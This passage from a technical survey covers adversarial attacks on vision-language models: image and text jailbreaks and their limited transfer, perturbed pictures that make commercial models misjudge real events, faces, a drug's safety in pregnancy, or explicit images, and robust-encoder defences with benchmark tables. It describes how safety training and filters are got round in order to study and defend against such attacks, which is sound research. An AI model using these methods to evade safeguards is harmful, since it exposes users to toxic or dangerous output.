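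The two views differ most on secrecy. Jain and colleagues note that commercial systems such as Apple's Face ID already depend on it, and they think a defence is valuable if it greatly increases the resources an attack needs. Nasr and colleagues reply that a defence which fails after a day on a cluster of ordinary GPUs is not secure in the cryptographic sense. Rando and colleagues accept that layered and secret defences have protected users, but object that outsiders cannot test them rigorously or repeat the results after a company updates its system. They also think newer models may have become harder to attack on average with little improvement in the worst case. Lowering the average success rate of attacks prevents much everyday misuse, but protects less where a single successful attack could do great damage.

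## Models that take both images and text

A vision-language model takes an image and a written prompt and answers in text. An attacker can target the same language model through the image, which is a continuous input, or through the prompt, which is discrete, so researchers can compare image and text attacks more directly than they could with two separate systems.

### From pixels to the language model

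In most open models of this kind, an image encoder, often CLIP's, turns the picture into a list of vectors. A projection, which can be as simple as one linear layer, converts these vectors into the form of the language model's token embeddings. The language model processes the converted vectors together with the prompt's embeddings and generates an answer token by token. LLaVA, a widely studied open model, connects CLIP's image encoder to the language model Vicuna in this way.

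An attacker with full access to the model can compute gradients from its answer back to the image's pixels. The vectors from an image also don't have to match any word. Miyato and colleagues, who perturbed word embeddings in 2016, assumed that no attacker could reach the embedding layer, but an image gives an attacker indirect access to that layer.

### The same models attacked through pictures and words

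An early comparison came from Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*. They attacked ALBEF, a model that can find the right caption for a picture. The attacker could change every pixel value by up to 2/255, replace one token of a caption, or do both. These are the success rates of the strongest attack of each kind on one dataset:

| What changes | Right caption loses first place | Right caption drops out of the top ten |
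|---|---|---|
| Caption | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| Picture | 60.0% | 42.9% |
| Both | 66.4% | 49.6% |

On a second dataset, changing the caption worked better than changing the picture, with first-place figures of 26.8% and 58.4% respectively. But there is no common scale for comparing a faint change to every pixel with one swapped word, so the experiment compares the two fields' customary limits on such changes as much as it compares images and text.

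In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues gave both kinds of attacker much more freedom. They tested whether chat models trained to avoid toxic language would still avoid it under attack. They first ran two existing text attacks, which could insert 30 tokens of any kind. The better one succeeded in up to 84% of cases on GPT-2 and 61% on LLaMA, neither of which had safety training, but in at most 8% on Vicuna, which did.

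The attacks might have failed on Vicuna because it was robust or because they were too weak. To find out, Carlini and colleagues built test cases known to have a solution. They used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2 produce an unlikely word, then checked whether the attacks could find any input with the same effect. The better attack solved 11.1% of the cases, and still only 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens, so its failure on Vicuna was little evidence of robustness. Schwinn and colleagues later applied the same idea of testing an attack where success is known to be possible when they proposed hiding a secret key in a model.

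Carlini and colleagues then attacked three open vision-language models, one of them in two versions, by altering the input image. The standard gradient attack from image research succeeded every time, with average L2 changes of only 0.86 to 3.91. The attack started from random pixels, so these distances don't show how visible the changes would be in a photograph. The attack on LLaVA required the smallest change. Carlini and colleagues call LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the others, but the distances they report differ by a factor of three to five.

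The result for MiniGPT-4 is the most informative, because its developers kept Vicuna's parameters fixed when they connected the image encoder. A picture could draw toxic text from a language model that text attacks had hardly affected. This proves that harmful inputs exist in the embedding space, but not that any sequence of real tokens has the same effect. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that such sequences exist. GCG, a text attack that appeared later in 2023, supported the conjecture by succeeding against Vicuna most of the time in Jain and colleagues' tests, although they counted harmful answers instead of particular toxic words. The gap between pictures and text in 2023 appears to have come mainly from weak text attacks.

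### Image jailbreaks rarely transfer

An attack on a commercial model usually has to transfer from a model that the attacker can inspect. Adversarial pictures often transfer between image classifiers. "Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" reported that GCG suffixes transferred to GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, though later researchers questioned how widely such suffixes work. These results give some reason to expect that a picture that jailbreaks one vision-language model will jailbreak others.

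In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between models, using more than 40 open models. Their images always jailbroke the model they were made for, usually for a wide range of harmful requests, but had almost no effect on other models, even those that shared its image encoder or language model. An image optimized against eight models at once jailbroke all eight, after about as many steps as an attack on one model needs, but failed on every model outside the group.

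Attacks transferred only between near-copies of a model. Schaeffer and colleagues took models with the same starting parameters and trained some of them on extra data. A picture made to attack the first model raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the model it was made for. Training the same model for longer also weakened the attack. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack. A picture made to attack eight near-copies at once transferred well to most of the remaining ones, but an outsider is unlikely to have eight near-copies of a commercial model.

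Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two reasons why these pictures transfer poorly between models. The first is that there are far more possible pictures than possible text suffixes. By their rough count, a 20-token suffix has about 10¹⁰⁰ possible forms, while one of their pictures has about 10 to the power of two million. So many pictures work on a given model that the search can succeed without finding one that exploits a weakness shared with other models. The second is the way the projection passes picture vectors into the language model. Transfer failed completely between two models that differed only in whether developers had trained the projection alone before training it together with the language model.

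*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) attacked models from the collection that Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used, but with text suffixes. These attacks could transfer, especially between models built on the same family of language models, so the models do not resist transferred attacks in general. The paper argues that text is the real input of such a model, whereas a picture acts more like a change to its internal activity. Language models of one family represent tokens in similar ways, but each vision-language model learns its own projection of images, so a direction that causes harmful output in one may have no meaning in another.

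### Misread pictures in current models

An attacker can also make a model misidentify an image without attacking its safety training. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered pictures so that public CLIP models would mistake them for something else, then tested them on commercial and open models whose internals they had not used. This kind of attack transfers between models much better than an image jailbreak. They think the most likely reason is that image encoders represent the content of pictures in similar ways, whatever language model follows.

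Researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented events, such as the Apollo 11 landing, and asked each model five times whether the event was real. They also altered pictures of ten celebrities so that each celebrity would pass for each of the other nine. Most of the changes stayed within 8/255, the limit RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10.

| Model | Real event called fake | Celebrity mistaken for the intended person | Celebrity not correctly named |
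|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100.0% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | declines to name people | declines to name people |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | declines to name people | declines to name people |

The last column may include some faces that a model would not have named anyway. Declining to name people is a policy, so these refusals don't measure how well a model perceives images. The researchers chose the pictures by hand, so these are not average rates for arbitrary photographs. However, a real attacker could also choose pictures and test several versions before using one.

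Some of the errors could cause serious harm. Given an altered picture of an acne drug that causes birth defects, five of the models said it was safe in pregnancy in all five attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and gave a warning. That attack needed changes of up to 32/255. Zhang and colleagues found that pictures with prominent writing, such as a medicine box, were harder to disguise, probably because the models read the words. Two commercial nudity filters let through all 100 altered versions of ten explicit pictures.

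Refusal training doesn't help against an attack that changes a picture so that the model misreads it, because the model's answer is consistent with its misreading. Unlike a jailbreak, this attack also needs changes that are hard to see, because it fails if the person looking at the picture notices something wrong.

A model's accuracy on ordinary pictures is a poor guide to its accuracy under attack. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) used PGD to attack LLaVA-1.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision on questions about pictures. In their tests, Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate before the attack but lost less accuracy under it, particularly when the changes to the pictures were larger.

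### Robust training for CLIP

Many vision-language models use CLIP's image encoder, so a more robust version of that encoder could protect all of them. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a picture and its caption get vectors pointing in similar directions. In zero-shot classification, which requires no further training, a developer writes a short caption for each class and picks the caption whose vector is closest to the picture's.

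Ordinary adversarial training on a labelled dataset damages this ability. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of defences for such models, it breaks the match between pictures and captions that CLIP learned in pre-training. TeCoA, which Chengzhi Mao and colleagues introduced, keeps the text encoder in the training to prevent this. For an altered picture x + δ of class y, it minimises

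L = −log [ exp(cos(f(x + δ), t_y)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(f(x + δ), t_c)/τ) ], summing over all classes c

Here f is the image encoder, t_c is the text encoder's vector for the caption of class c, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates the classes. If the attack moves the vector for a picture of a cat towards the vector for "a photo of a dog", the training moves it back towards the vector for "a photo of a cat".

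Schlarmann and colleagues dropped the text in *Robust CLIP* (2024). Their method, FARE, needs no labels and asks only that an altered picture keep the vector that the original encoder f₀ gave the unaltered one:

min over f of max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖²

This training method has the same min-max form as other adversarial training. The new encoder produces vectors close to the old ones, so a developer can put it into LLaVA without retraining the language model.

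Both methods fine-tune an existing CLIP on ImageNet. Wang, Xie and colleagues (*Double Visual Defense*, 2025) suspected that ImageNet was too narrow for this, and trained a CLIP-like model on adversarial pictures from the start. Cihang Xie had earlier led the work on AdvProp. The attack alters pictures so that they match the wrong captions, and the image encoder learns to match them to the right ones. The text encoder receives only unaltered captions and stays fixed. Training the resulting model, ΔCLIP, took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips and processed about 5.8 billion samples drawn from a web dataset.

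These are zero-shot accuracies on ImageNet and on Stanford Cars, a set of car photographs. The attacker may change each pixel value by up to 4/255.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Cars, clean | Cars, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 79.4% | 0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 37.8% | 8.5% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 63.8% | 12.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 91.7% | 88.0% |

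TeCoA and FARE look much better on ImageNet, their own training data, than on cars, which fits Wang and colleagues' suspicion of overfitting. ΔCLIP's advantage is also large on most of the other datasets, but not on EuroSAT's satellite images. There it scored 37.8% on clean images, compared with 61.4% for CLIP, and 5.0% under attack, compared with 11.1% for FARE.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial pre-training, because ΔCLIP is also a larger network than the other three, and its training used different data, some machine-written captions and an extra captioning task. Size and data alone are unlikely to explain its robustness, since undefended CLIP scored zero under attack, but they may explain much of its clean accuracy. The evaluation used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, so running all four could somewhat lower the reported accuracy under attack.

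### From a robust encoder to a robust answer

Wang and colleagues then put each encoder into LLaVA and attacked the whole system by altering the picture. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100, and they used accuracy to score answers to questions about pictures. The last row adds their second defence, which continues adversarial training while LLaVA learns to follow instructions. During this training, the attack alters the picture to make the next word of the right answer less probable.

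| Image encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | Captions, 8/255 | Answers, clean | Answers, 4/255 | Answers, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 94.0 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 61.8% | 31.3% | 22.4% |
| FARE | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| ΔCLIP, second defence | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

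A robust encoder therefore protects the model's text output even without changes to the language model's training. The second defence adds little at 4/255 but raises answer accuracy by 11.3 points at 8/255, while lowering accuracy on unaltered pictures by 5.3 points. It cannot replace the robust encoder, because the same training with ordinary CLIP made the model collapse.

TeCoA and FARE also lose fine detail. On questions that require reading words in a picture, LLaVA's clean accuracy was 37.0% with CLIP, 26.2% with FARE, 19.5% with TeCoA and 42.7% with ΔCLIP. The models with TeCoA and FARE were more likely to misjudge whether an object was in the picture.

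In a separate test, the attacker tried to make LLaVA output one exact sentence, such as false advice to sell shares. The attack always worked with ordinary CLIP and never worked at 4/255 with any hardened encoder. At 16/255, in 60 attempts each, it worked 65.0% of the time with FARE, 26.7% with TeCoA and 3.3% with Wang and colleagues' two defences combined. TeCoA's lower rate doesn't necessarily make it a better defence than FARE, because the attack would also fail against a model that didn't use the image. At 4/255, where neither ever produced the sentence, TeCoA's captions scored 65.2 and FARE's 80.4, compared with 107.8 for the model with both defences.

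Researchers have also trained these encoders with preference training, a method from language research that developers use on chat models. In *AdPO*, Liu, Gui and colleagues (2025) had a small vision-language model describe a picture before and after an attack, and treated the first description as the better answer. Preference training preserved accuracy on clean pictures but did little for robustness, so they added a second term to the training objective that trains the model to give the original description for the altered picture. Only the image encoder changes, so it can be reused in a larger model. They report better results than TeCoA and FARE on both clean and attacked pictures.

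Researchers still disagree about how much text should guide the training. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) restores the text guidance that FARE removed. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the original text encoder to limit how far an image's vector can move during training.

None of these encoders protects against a harmful prompt, and Wang and colleagues left text attacks to future work. The two problems may be closely linked, because when they attacked the images given to their most robust models with changes of up to 16/255, parts of the attacker's sentence began to appear in the picture as visible writing. An encoder that ignored such writing would be unable to read ordinary signs and labels.
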